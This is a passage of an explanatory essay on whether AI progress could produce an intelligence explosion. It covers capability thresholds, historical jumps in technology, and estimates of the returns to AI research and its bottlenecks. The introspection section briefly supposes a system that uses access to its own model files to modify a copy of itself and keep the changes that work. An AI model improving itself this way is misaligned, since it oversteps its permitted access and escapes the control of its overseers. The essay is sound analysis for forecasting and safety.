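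|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 1 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

On the 100-step task, raising the success rate of each step by less than five percentage points turns a system that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. A customer who pays only for finished work would see a useless system become useful, even though a researcher counting errors would report steady progress.

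The practical jump can still take a long time. Raising per-step accuracy from 95% to 99.9% means making a fiftieth as many mistakes. If the error rate halved every year, success on the 100-step task would rise from 0.6% to 8% after one year, then to 28%, 53%, 73% and 86% over the next four. If it halved every two months, the same rise would take ten months.

Anyone who knew the AI's reliability per step and its trend could also estimate when long tasks would become possible, much as Fermi predicted which layer would make his pile critical. The estimate would fail if the AI learned to catch its own mistakes. A system that got 95% of steps right but corrected nine out of ten errors would effectively get 99.5% right, and its chance of completing a 100-step task would rise from 0.6% to 61%.

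### Jumps that survive a change of metric

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Some later experiments found jumps that remain when the metric is changed. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports one by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On certain tasks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a threshold, and the same threshold appeared with continuous metrics. Loss is also a better candidate than size for the critical quantity, because it reflects the quality of training as well as the number of parameters.

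*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes abrupt changes that appear together on several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. This is better evidence that the model reorganised internally than a jump in one test score would be. But a change in how a small model uses words is much smaller than a system suddenly gaining the ability to do science.

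Averages can also hide jumps. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps, while others still appear in how results vary between training runs. When developers train the same model several times from different random starting points, some runs may acquire an ability while others don't. If two runs in ten have the ability at one model size, five at the next and eight at the one after, the average rises gradually even though each run that acquires the ability does so abruptly.

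*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that pooling easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold even when progress on each group is smoother. It considers a claim of emergence stronger if the jump holds up when researchers change the metric, examine easy and hard questions separately, change the prompt, and look for the mechanism inside the model.

Some researchers think the curves are the wrong evidence. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) judge the claims by the standards of complexity science. Temperature is emergent because we can use it and a few other large-scale quantities to predict a gas's behaviour without tracking the molecules. Similarly, an AI ability would be emergent only if a simpler internal mechanism explained the behaviour without reference to every parameter. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and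 note that researchers have yet to apply it to most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list.

Some of the jumps are therefore probably real, but they are narrow and happen at very different scales. In Wei and colleagues' examples, the largest threshold is more than ten thousand times the smallest. If hundreds of abilities each appear abruptly but at different times, overall ability can still rise fairly smoothly. A singularity would need a capability threshold that affects many important abilities at once, and none of these experiments found one.

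### Jumps in older technologies

Other technologies show how unusual a large jump in AI abilities would be. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, later expanded) examined 38 trends and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in five, a 95-year discontinuity.

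| Development | Measure | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 years |
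| AlexNet image-recognition system, 2012 | Errors in labelling images | Under 10 years |
| Chess programs, 1984 to 2018 | Elo rating | Under 10 years |

Ten events produced a clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and about a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. AI Impacts had chosen trends that looked likely to jump, so it treats that share as a rough upper limit for technology in general. The two AI trends had no large jumps, though the image recognition trend had only two years of data before AlexNet.

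In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace of AI Impacts explains how steady improvement produced the 1919 jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Ships held the record until aeroplanes could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Aeroplanes had been getting faster all that time, but their extra speed didn't count towards the record until they could make the crossing. Once they could, the record rose to about four times the speed of the fastest liners.

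The same thing happened with missiles. An unpowered object has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first missile with enough range was certain to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that anyone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted this. Steady progress in one measure can therefore cause a predictable jump in another.

Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the curve people expected. Compared with a linear or exponential trend in ship size, the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the growth of British warships had been closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years afterward, so the hyperbolic growth ended in stagnation.

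Grace also found that jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### Crossing the human range

If there is a threshold near human level, AI should improve quickly from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans. AI Impacts tested this by estimating how long several kinds of AI took to cross that range.

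| Task | Range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years, 1957 to 2006 |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | Over 30 years, ending in 2017 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to strong professional | About 20 years, 1998 to 2018 |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below expert to expert | About 10 years |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained to trained person | 3 years, 2012 to 2015 |

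The chess estimate comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and covers ratings from about 800 to nearly 2,900. On this measure, programs didn't overtake the best human players until nine years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. For Go, Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) could establish only that programs were better than beginners by 1987. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player thirty years later.

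Some of the endpoints are uncertain. Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) takes its starting date from conversations with programmers, and the final system beat a leading professional but was not clearly better than all professionals. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* covers only the last part of the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses the median of five people as the untrained level and the better of two annotators as the trained level.

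Machines took decades to cross the human range in chess and Go, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this range is narrow and machines cross it almost at once. But each of those systems was developed for a single task. A general model can improve at many tasks in a single round of training, so it could cross the human range in several tasks much faster than the older systems crossed it in one.

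### A steady index and a sudden leap

In 2026, two measures of general AI systems seemed to disagree about whether progress was smooth. One was the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests. Epoch's 2026 page on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra lists the best score as 167 in September, up from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch gives for the period since September 2024.

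AI scores rose sharply within months on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI systems have to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. People can solve all the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. It later reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Both later scores used the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), so they can be compared directly.

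Progress can look sudden on a single test and steady on an index of many tests. Scores on a single test usually follow an S-shaped curve. On a hard test, they barely rise when models first improve, then climb quickly, and finally level off near the maximum. An index that combines tests of different difficulty can keep rising steadily because scores on harder tests start to climb as scores on easier ones level off.

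The ARC-AGI-3 scores look more regular when treated as success rates and converted to odds. The odds of success were about 1 to 200 in March, 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September, so they doubled roughly every three weeks in both periods. Three scores from two companies' models are not enough to establish a trend, and a test score isn't exactly a chance of success, but extremely fast, fairly even progress could explain these scores without a sudden break.

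These figures don't rule out a threshold either. The odds of success on this test rose more than 300-fold in about six months, while the index would have gained only about 8 points at its recent pace. General ability may have reached the steep part of the curve for this test, or developers may have made unusual progress on the particular skills it requires. The index can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because a large gain on one test has little effect on an index that combines many tests.

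The harness also made a large difference. On the same day that Astra scored 62.7%, the ARC Prize Foundation recorded a score of 99.9% for it with a harness that used context-management features that OpenAI designed, which affect what information the model has available as it works. The two scores suggest that a change outside the model can greatly increase what it achieves, but they do not show progress over time.

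### A missing piece

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for such a threshold. It suggests that weak long-term memory, or an inability to keep learning after training, may be limiting AI in a way that never limited people. Fixing the problem might suddenly make AI far more capable, much as modest changes to ape brains eventually produced people who went to the moon.

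The arithmetic of this argument is sound. Suppose a job has three parts, and an AI must get all of them right. It does two of them correctly 99% of the time, but the third requires remembering what happened last month, and it gets that right only 5% of the time. The AI then completes about 5% of jobs. If a new memory system raises the third figure to 99%, the AI completes about 97%. Until then, further progress on the first two parts would hardly have helped.

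Whether the jump is sudden then depends on how the missing piece arrives. Aircraft range improved gradually, but planes could cross the ocean only once their range exceeded its width. Partial memory, however, could already be useful for many jobs, in which case better memory would bring a series of smaller gains. The two Astra scores are evidence that managing information better can matter a lot, but they come from one test, and the better harness might help much less with a job that lasts for months.

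Researchers have also been wrong about what a model needs to gain an ability. When GPT-3 failed to tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. According to Wei and colleagues, PaLM later did better than chance on this task without the major design changes GPT-3's developers had proposed, mainly because it was larger.

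*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* acknowledges that nobody knows which piece AI is missing, or whether any is. It notes that the human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and that AI models grew about a thousandfold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, based on an unofficial estimate of GPT-4's size. That growth equals about five fourfold increases, which made the models far more useful but didn't produce a jump in ability like the one between chimpanzees and people. Size alone is therefore probably not the missing piece, at least over that range.

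### A threshold for introspection

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a missing piece, starting from von Neumann's work on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann argued that below a critical size such machines can make only simpler ones, while above it they can make machines at least as complex as themselves, and the process "can become explosive". His design for a self-reproducing machine includes a blueprint of itself. The machine builds a new machine from the blueprint and attaches a copy of the blueprint to it, so changes to the blueprint can pass to later generations.

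Zhang and colleagues replace self-reproduction with introspection, a program's ability to simulate its own operation. Their theoretical program simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and rewrites its own code. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program can exist. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a self-contained program can make complete and directed changes to itself only if it has a description of its whole self and a way to read that description.

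They then conjecture that an AI system can keep improving itself without human help only if it has this structure. They argue that current models lack it, citing experiments in which models revising their own answers stopped improving after a few rounds or failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. Evidence on whether models have special knowledge of themselves is mixed. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained to predict that behaviour, while Song and colleagues found no such advantage in a different test of 21 models.

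These results are compatible with the conjecture, but also with other explanations. A model could also stop improving because it can't distinguish good revisions from bad ones, or because training on its own output makes its data less varied, which Zhang and colleagues call a separate problem. Von Neumann's machines can evolve without understanding themselves, through random changes to the blueprint and selection among the results.

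AI developers already have a blueprint of each model in its code and parameters. A system with access to those files could change a copy, run it and keep the changes that work, even if it couldn't simulate itself. The proof about self-contained programs doesn't rule this out, because the system would rely on outside computers and tests. Zhang and colleagues also give no scale for how completely a system models itself, so their threshold has no critical value to watch for.

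## Are the returns to AI research high enough?

An intelligence explosion depends on the feedback loop, unless crossing a capability threshold causes it in one jump. The loop continues only if AI research yields enough to sustain further research. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) argues that it won't yield enough. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence but disputes how fast they would improve after that.

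### Fishing in a deep pond

Thorstad's main argument is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The easy fish near the surface go first, and every later catch takes longer. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

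His most relevant example is computer chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held over those years only because the industry used far more labour and capital.

Thorstad argues that replacing researchers with machines would not solve this problem. He concedes that research slows partly because there is more and more existing knowledge to master, and that AI would master it better than people. But new ideas would still be scarce, whether people or machines were looking for them. Even a small decline in productivity becomes a large one when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

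Bostrom considered a case in which recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system smarter, falls in inverse proportion to the system's intelligence, so that intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. To support this assumption, he supposed that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he thought was about what Moore's law and better software had delivered. Thorstad uses the chip figures to object that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant.

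He is right about the effort, but correcting the figure makes only a small difference. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. An eighteen-fold rise in research effort is about four doublings, so the number of transistors doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. In the growth equations, Bostrom's assumption amounts to a power p of 2. The correction lowers p to about 1.8, which is still well above the threshold of 1, provided that researchers don't duplicate each other's work.

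An explosion can therefore happen even if research productivity is falling, provided that improvements add to the research effort faster than ideas get harder to find. Improvements in chips didn't add nearly enough, because a chip with twice as many transistors can't do the work of twice as many chip designers.

Thorstad makes a similar point about intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but it would be odd to say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He reports that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. This is a fair warning against using hardware growth to measure growth in intelligence. But whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale, as with Elo ratings in chess,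 and each equal gain on a test could still bring the same percentage gain in research.

Thorstad's other arguments are about what research needs besides ideas. If programmers can speed up only nine-tenths of an algorithm's work, the whole algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast. Better AI also takes energy, raw materials and factories, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Physics also limits how small transistors can get, and those in the best circuits are only about ten atoms across. A new chip plant costs billions of dollars.

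These obstacles count most against growth that continues for many orders of magnitude, which is what Thorstad means by the singularity hypothesis. He allows that declining productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people know. AI that became a hundred times better at research in a year and then stalled would alarm most people, but it would be consistent with his argument.

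### How to estimate r

The usual reply to Thorstad is that good ideas may still be easy enough to find in AI software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that the feedback from AI systems doing AI research could overcome diminishing returns, even with no additional chips. Whether it does depends on r, the returns to research, which is how many times the efficiency of AI doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling research makes AI 2.8 times as efficient, so the same computers can do 2.8 times as much research. If r is 0.5, AI becomes only 1.4 times as efficient, which isn't enough to double research again.

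Nobody can measure r by watching AI do all the research, because that has never happened. Economists infer it from years when people did nearly all of it. Suppose that efficiency grew at a steady percentage rate while the research effort also grew at a steady rate. The extra effort must then have just made up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the Jones equation, this means that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so

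r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

If efficiency doubles every year and research effort doubles every 18 months, for example, r is 1.5.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives Eth and Davidson's range for r as 1 to 4 and compares it with estimates by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, and by Ho and Parker Whitfill.

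| Estimate | Type of software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Three of the four ranges include 1. The exception is the range for language models, the software that matters most here, but it lies only just above 1. The chess figure is the main reason for doubt. At an r of 0.83, doubling the research makes a program about 1.8 times as efficient, so each round of improvement would be slightly too small to sustain the next. Chess engines are narrow programs, though, and ideas for improving them may run out sooner than ideas for improving general ones.

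The estimate of r depends at least as much on what counts as research effort as on the choice of software. Tadepalli's baseline for efficiency is growth of about 2.5 times a year, while staff at the leading AI companies grew about 2.4 times a year after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Dividing the growth rates gives an r of 1.07. If the computing power that companies use for experiments also counts as effort, total effort grew faster and r falls to 0.8. If effort means research and engineering staff across the whole sector, whose numbers grew by only about 23% a year, r rises to about 4.4.

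The right measure of research effort depends on where the leading companies get their ideas. Their own hiring is the relevant figure if they find most of their ideas in-house, but it overstates how much extra effort the progress required if they take many from universities and smaller companies.

### More researchers, same computers

Past research effort also included a great deal of new hardware, which a software intelligence explosion would not have. The estimates in the table could therefore be too high if progress came from bigger experiments as much as from more people. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing on the final training of its models, and most of the rest on experiments.

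Eth and Davidson consider this bottleneck, along with the months it takes to train a new system from scratch, and conclude that AI researchers might find ways around both. For example, better algorithms might reduce the computing each experiment needs. If a test needs a tenth as much computing as before, the same computers can run ten times as many tests.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, or how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above 1, enough of one can make up for any shortage of the other.

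They got two incompatible results. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted all the computing that companies used for research, but −0.10, with a margin of error that includes zero, when they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models. Suppose that researchers and computing matter equally to begin with, and AI supplies a hundred times as much research labour on the same computers. Research output would then rise about 35-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, but wouldn't rise if it is zero.

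How much fixed computing limits AI research therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, it slows them only slightly. If each new idea needs a test close to the size of the latest model, fixed computing is a major barrier, and it becomes a bigger one as models grow.

Some evidence supports the wall. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations and estimated how much each contributed to efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The innovations they could account for made training about 6,930 times as efficient at the scale of the largest models. Only a factor of about 2.6 came from changes that help equally at every scale. A laboratory limited to small experiments would have had trouble seeing the value of the other changes, because their benefit depends on scale.

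*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly limited computing could hold up an intelligence explosion. In an extreme case, an AI's ability equals its training computing, T, multiplied by either T or the quality of its algorithms, A, whichever is smaller. With T at 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A further, even to a million, adds nothing until somebody builds more computers.

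But they also give another explanation for Gundlach's result, which is that companies expected ever more computing power and so looked for methods that would bring gains at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work on the chips they had, though nobody knows how many such methods there are to find.

Data could also run short. In 2025, Erdil, Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett were among those who saw a lack of good training data as a possible limit on AI's abilities. Ho and colleagues, however, argued in 2024 that most algorithmic improvements make the available data go further. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may be able to help build the practice environments in which newer models learn, but they see filtering the text used in initial training as more of a one-time gain.

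They call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, although both researchers are among their co-authors. An AI company could get better evidence by randomly assigning extra researchers to some teams and extra computing to others, but that would be expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the computing, and with both.

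### A thousand students and one Alec Radford

Using a single r also treats research labour as one quantity, which assumes that enough poor researchers can always replace a good one. Tadepalli points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to millions of copies of a mediocre AI.

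Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, therefore divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. In his model, AI can contribute more to research by becoming more efficient, so that the same computers get more done on the automated tasks, or by becoming more capable, so that it can take on tasks that only people could do before. He holds the number of human researchers and the stock of computers fixed, and asks whether progress still speeds up.

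Greater efficiency alone isn't enough for a singularity. If AI gets a thousand times better at writing code but people still have to choose every experiment, their choices will soon limit how fast research can go. Greater capability alone isn't enough either, because an AI that learns to do more tasks on the same computers has to divide its time among them.

Tadepalli turns this into two conditions. Let each 1% advance in AI technology raise efficiency by η% and shrink the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. As before, λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work and β for ideas getting harder to find. The two returns are

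efficiency returns = λη ÷ β

capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ) × β)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. An explosion happens only if both are above 1. The smaller of the two decides how strongly progress eventually accelerates, so a very high value for one can't make up for a low value for the other.

σ matters because it determines how much the remaining human tasks hold everything back. Even if AI labour were unlimited, research could not exceed a ceiling:

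ceiling = human-only research capacity ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do. Tadepalli's baseline for σ is 0.61, which makes the exponent about 2.56. Automating half the tasks then allows about 6 times as much research as people could do by themselves, and automating 90% allows about 370 times as much.

With σ at zero, where tasks can't substitute for each other at all, the ceilings would be only 2 and 10. The second is Thorstad's tenfold limit for an algorithm with one part that can't be sped up. Even then, automation helps somewhat, because the people who did the automated tasks move to the others. With σ at 0.61, abundant automated work also makes up for some of the shortage of other work. For example, a laboratory with unlimited coding might try ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

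Computers and AI labour are both limited, so the ceiling is not a forecast. The next table uses Tadepalli's formula for research capacity to show how much research gets done compared with what people could do alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | AI labour 1,000 times human labour | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | About 210 | About 370 |
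| 99% | 11 | About 960 | About 134,000 |

In the top row, a hundred times more AI labour hardly helps, because people still have to do half the tasks. In the column for 10 times human labour, going from 90% to 99% automation adds nothing, because there isn't enough AI labour to take advantage of it. Big gains require both more automation and more AI labour.

### Efficiency is the weaker leg

Tadepalli estimated both returns from recent trends. Efficiency in running AI matters more here than efficiency in training it, because it determines how many artificial researchers a set of computers can support. But training efficiency has a longer record, so he combined one estimate based on running AI with three based on training. The last column below divides each estimate by his figure for the growth of research staff, to show what the efficiency returns would be if that estimate were the only evidence.

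| Evidence | Weight | Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models that reach a fixed score on science questions | 1/2 | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
| Computing needed to train language models to a fixed standard | 1/6 | 2.7 times | 1.2 |
| Computing needed to train image-recognition systems to a fixed standard | 1/6 | 2.5 times | 1.1 |
| Training improvements that help equally at every scale | 1/6 | 1.09 times | 0.1 |

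The weighted result is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, a doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the required factor of 2. Without the last row, the result would be about 1.25. That row comes from Gundlach's work on scale, so the estimate still depends on the dispute over large experiments that it was supposed to avoid.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes half the time. This horizon doubled about every 131 days after 2023. He attributes 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power for training, which would stop growing in the explosion he models.

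To convert task lengths into a share of research, he needed to know how much of the work is in long tasks. He fitted a curve to the longest of the times that skilled people needed for 96 of METR's tasks. On that curve, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could previously do. If people still had to do 10% of the work, one doubling would leave them with 4%, and another with 1.6%.

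This gives capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. Doubling research cuts the human share of tasks by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the ceiling on research by a factor of about 11.

The apparent margin is uncertain because the part of the curve that matters is based on only 15 tasks, those that took people more than four hours. None took longer than 18.5 hours, whereas research projects can last months. If the curve is fitted to every task over an hour, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. They fall by about as much if tasks can't substitute for each other. With both changes, they fall to about 0.5 and the condition fails. METR's tasks also have a clear goal and automatic scoring, so they probably miss much of what people mean by research judgement.

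To see how this uncertainty affects the conclusion, Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The typical capability return in these draws is 2.01, well below the baseline of 3.45, mainly because he drew σ evenly from 0 to 0.83 and most of that range is below 0.61.

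Tadepalli warns that 49% is the share of draws from ranges he chose that end in an explosion, not the probability of one, and that other reasonable ranges would give a different share. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of draws, and uncertainty about how fast it is improving accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Explosions occur in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

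Efficiency is also where a small change could matter most. In the model, lowering the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 1 rules out an explosion however quickly AI takes over research tasks. In practice, nobody knows these returns that precisely, so a government could not tell whether it had lowered them enough.

### What holding things fixed leaves out

Tadepalli's model includes the computing that runs artificial researchers, but not the computing needed to train new models or run experiments, so it can't test the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. He presents the model as a theory of what AI labour could contribute, and calls experimental computing one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion. Including that computing would presumably lower the odds of an explosion.

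Other omissions probably have the opposite effect. An AI that became much better than any person at choosing research directions would count in the model only as more efficient at that task. The model also never allows AI to do every task, so we can learn little from it about a laboratory with no human researchers. Some of the data also come from different periods, with the growth of research staff measured since late 2022 but the fall in running costs only from April 2024 to November 2025.

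The supply of chips would not stay fixed for long either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a growth singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. This is the same kind of condition as Tadepalli's capability leg, and nobody has shown that automation will keep up that pace.

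The economic loop can therefore sustain an explosion that software alone could not, but it is slower. Chip plants and power stations take years to build, so the takeoff would be closer to soft than hard.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues approached the problem from the other end. Instead of asking where the trends would lead, they asked whether the loop already sustains itself. They call progress a self-sustaining acceleration when AI would keep speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies the links in the loop:

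returns to research × effect of AI's ability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI's ability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Their product has to exceed 1 for the same reason Fermi's k had to. A low elasticity at any step weakens the whole loop, however high the others are.

They use 1 for the returns to research, because AI efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its effect on research effort as the percentage gained per index point. On that scale, the effect of efficiency on ability is about 6.5, so the loop sustains itself if each index point adds more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, to the research effort.

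The choice of index does not affect the product, because a different scale would raise one link and lower another by the same factor. This answers part of Thorstad's objection that exponential growth in computing brings only linear gains in performance. A constant number of points per doubling of efficiency is enough, as long as each point adds 15% to research.

At present, each point seems to add less. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers then, but Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. That makes the product of the three links about 0.56, well short of 1. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration yet.

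They think the true figure is probably even lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because human labour is only part of research. But 9% is an average, and the benefit has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points brought a gain of about 19%, which is above the threshold. So an average over a year and a half doesn't show whether the loop has just become strong enough.

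They suggest another way to measure the same link, which gives more reason for doubt. A company that spends sensibly will spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes. The effect of AI's ability on research effort should then equal the share of research spending that goes on running AI, multiplied by a measure of how easily better models can replace additional copies. Older studies put that measure between 0.15 and 0.3. For the effect to reach the 15% threshold, running AI would have to take up about half of all research spending at 0.3, and all of it at 0.15. No company publishes its share, but Cunningham and colleagues think spending on running AI is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

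Passing the threshold might also bring only a "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model has two parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that part cuts the total cost by 45%, and even an infinite improvement cuts it only by half. Any further savings must come from the other part. Some parts also have limits. If a piece of software already uses its chips at 50% efficiency, its efficiency can at most double.

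AI will probably first speed up the parts of AI research where a computer can check the result, such as making code run faster. It might take much longer to help with new model designs, which take large experiments to judge. The acceleration could then stay within the checkable problems that Ord described, while AI's usefulness in the rest of the economy grew at the old pace.

Tadepalli's 49% and this "not yet" are answers to different questions, and both methods put the returns to research close to 1. They differ in how much of the research AI is doing. In Tadepalli's model, AI eventually becomes so important to research that, if the capability condition holds, doubling its efficiency doubles the research effort. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, doubling AI's efficiency now raises the effort by a little under 50%. That increase should move towards 100% as AI takes on more of the work,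 unless one of the bottlenecks prevents it.

The methods also fail in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues measure how strongly each part of the loop responds and make few assumptions about how research works, so they can say little about how those responses will change. Tadepalli has to make many assumptions, including that a task's length measures its difficulty and that automation follows the same curve for tasks far longer than any METR has timed. These assumptions let him project historical trends forward, but if they are wrong, more data on the same trends won't reveal the error.

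In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill describe their own figures as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They found no overwhelming argument for a fizzle and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The returns to research are so close to 1 that modest errors in either direction would change the answer. AI companies already have the most useful missing figures, including how quickly their algorithms are improving and how much of their research budget they spend on running AI.

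## How much of AI research does AI now do?

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI writes most of the code and leads about a quarter of the research. By October 2026 its models were improving at perhaps twice their earlier pace. People still supervised the work. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, which either produced them itself or controlled how much of the evidence outsiders could publish.

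### Shares of the work

Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how much of the thinking Claude does, because Claude counts as the author even if an engineer had the idea for a change, described it in a sentence and rejected the first two attempts.

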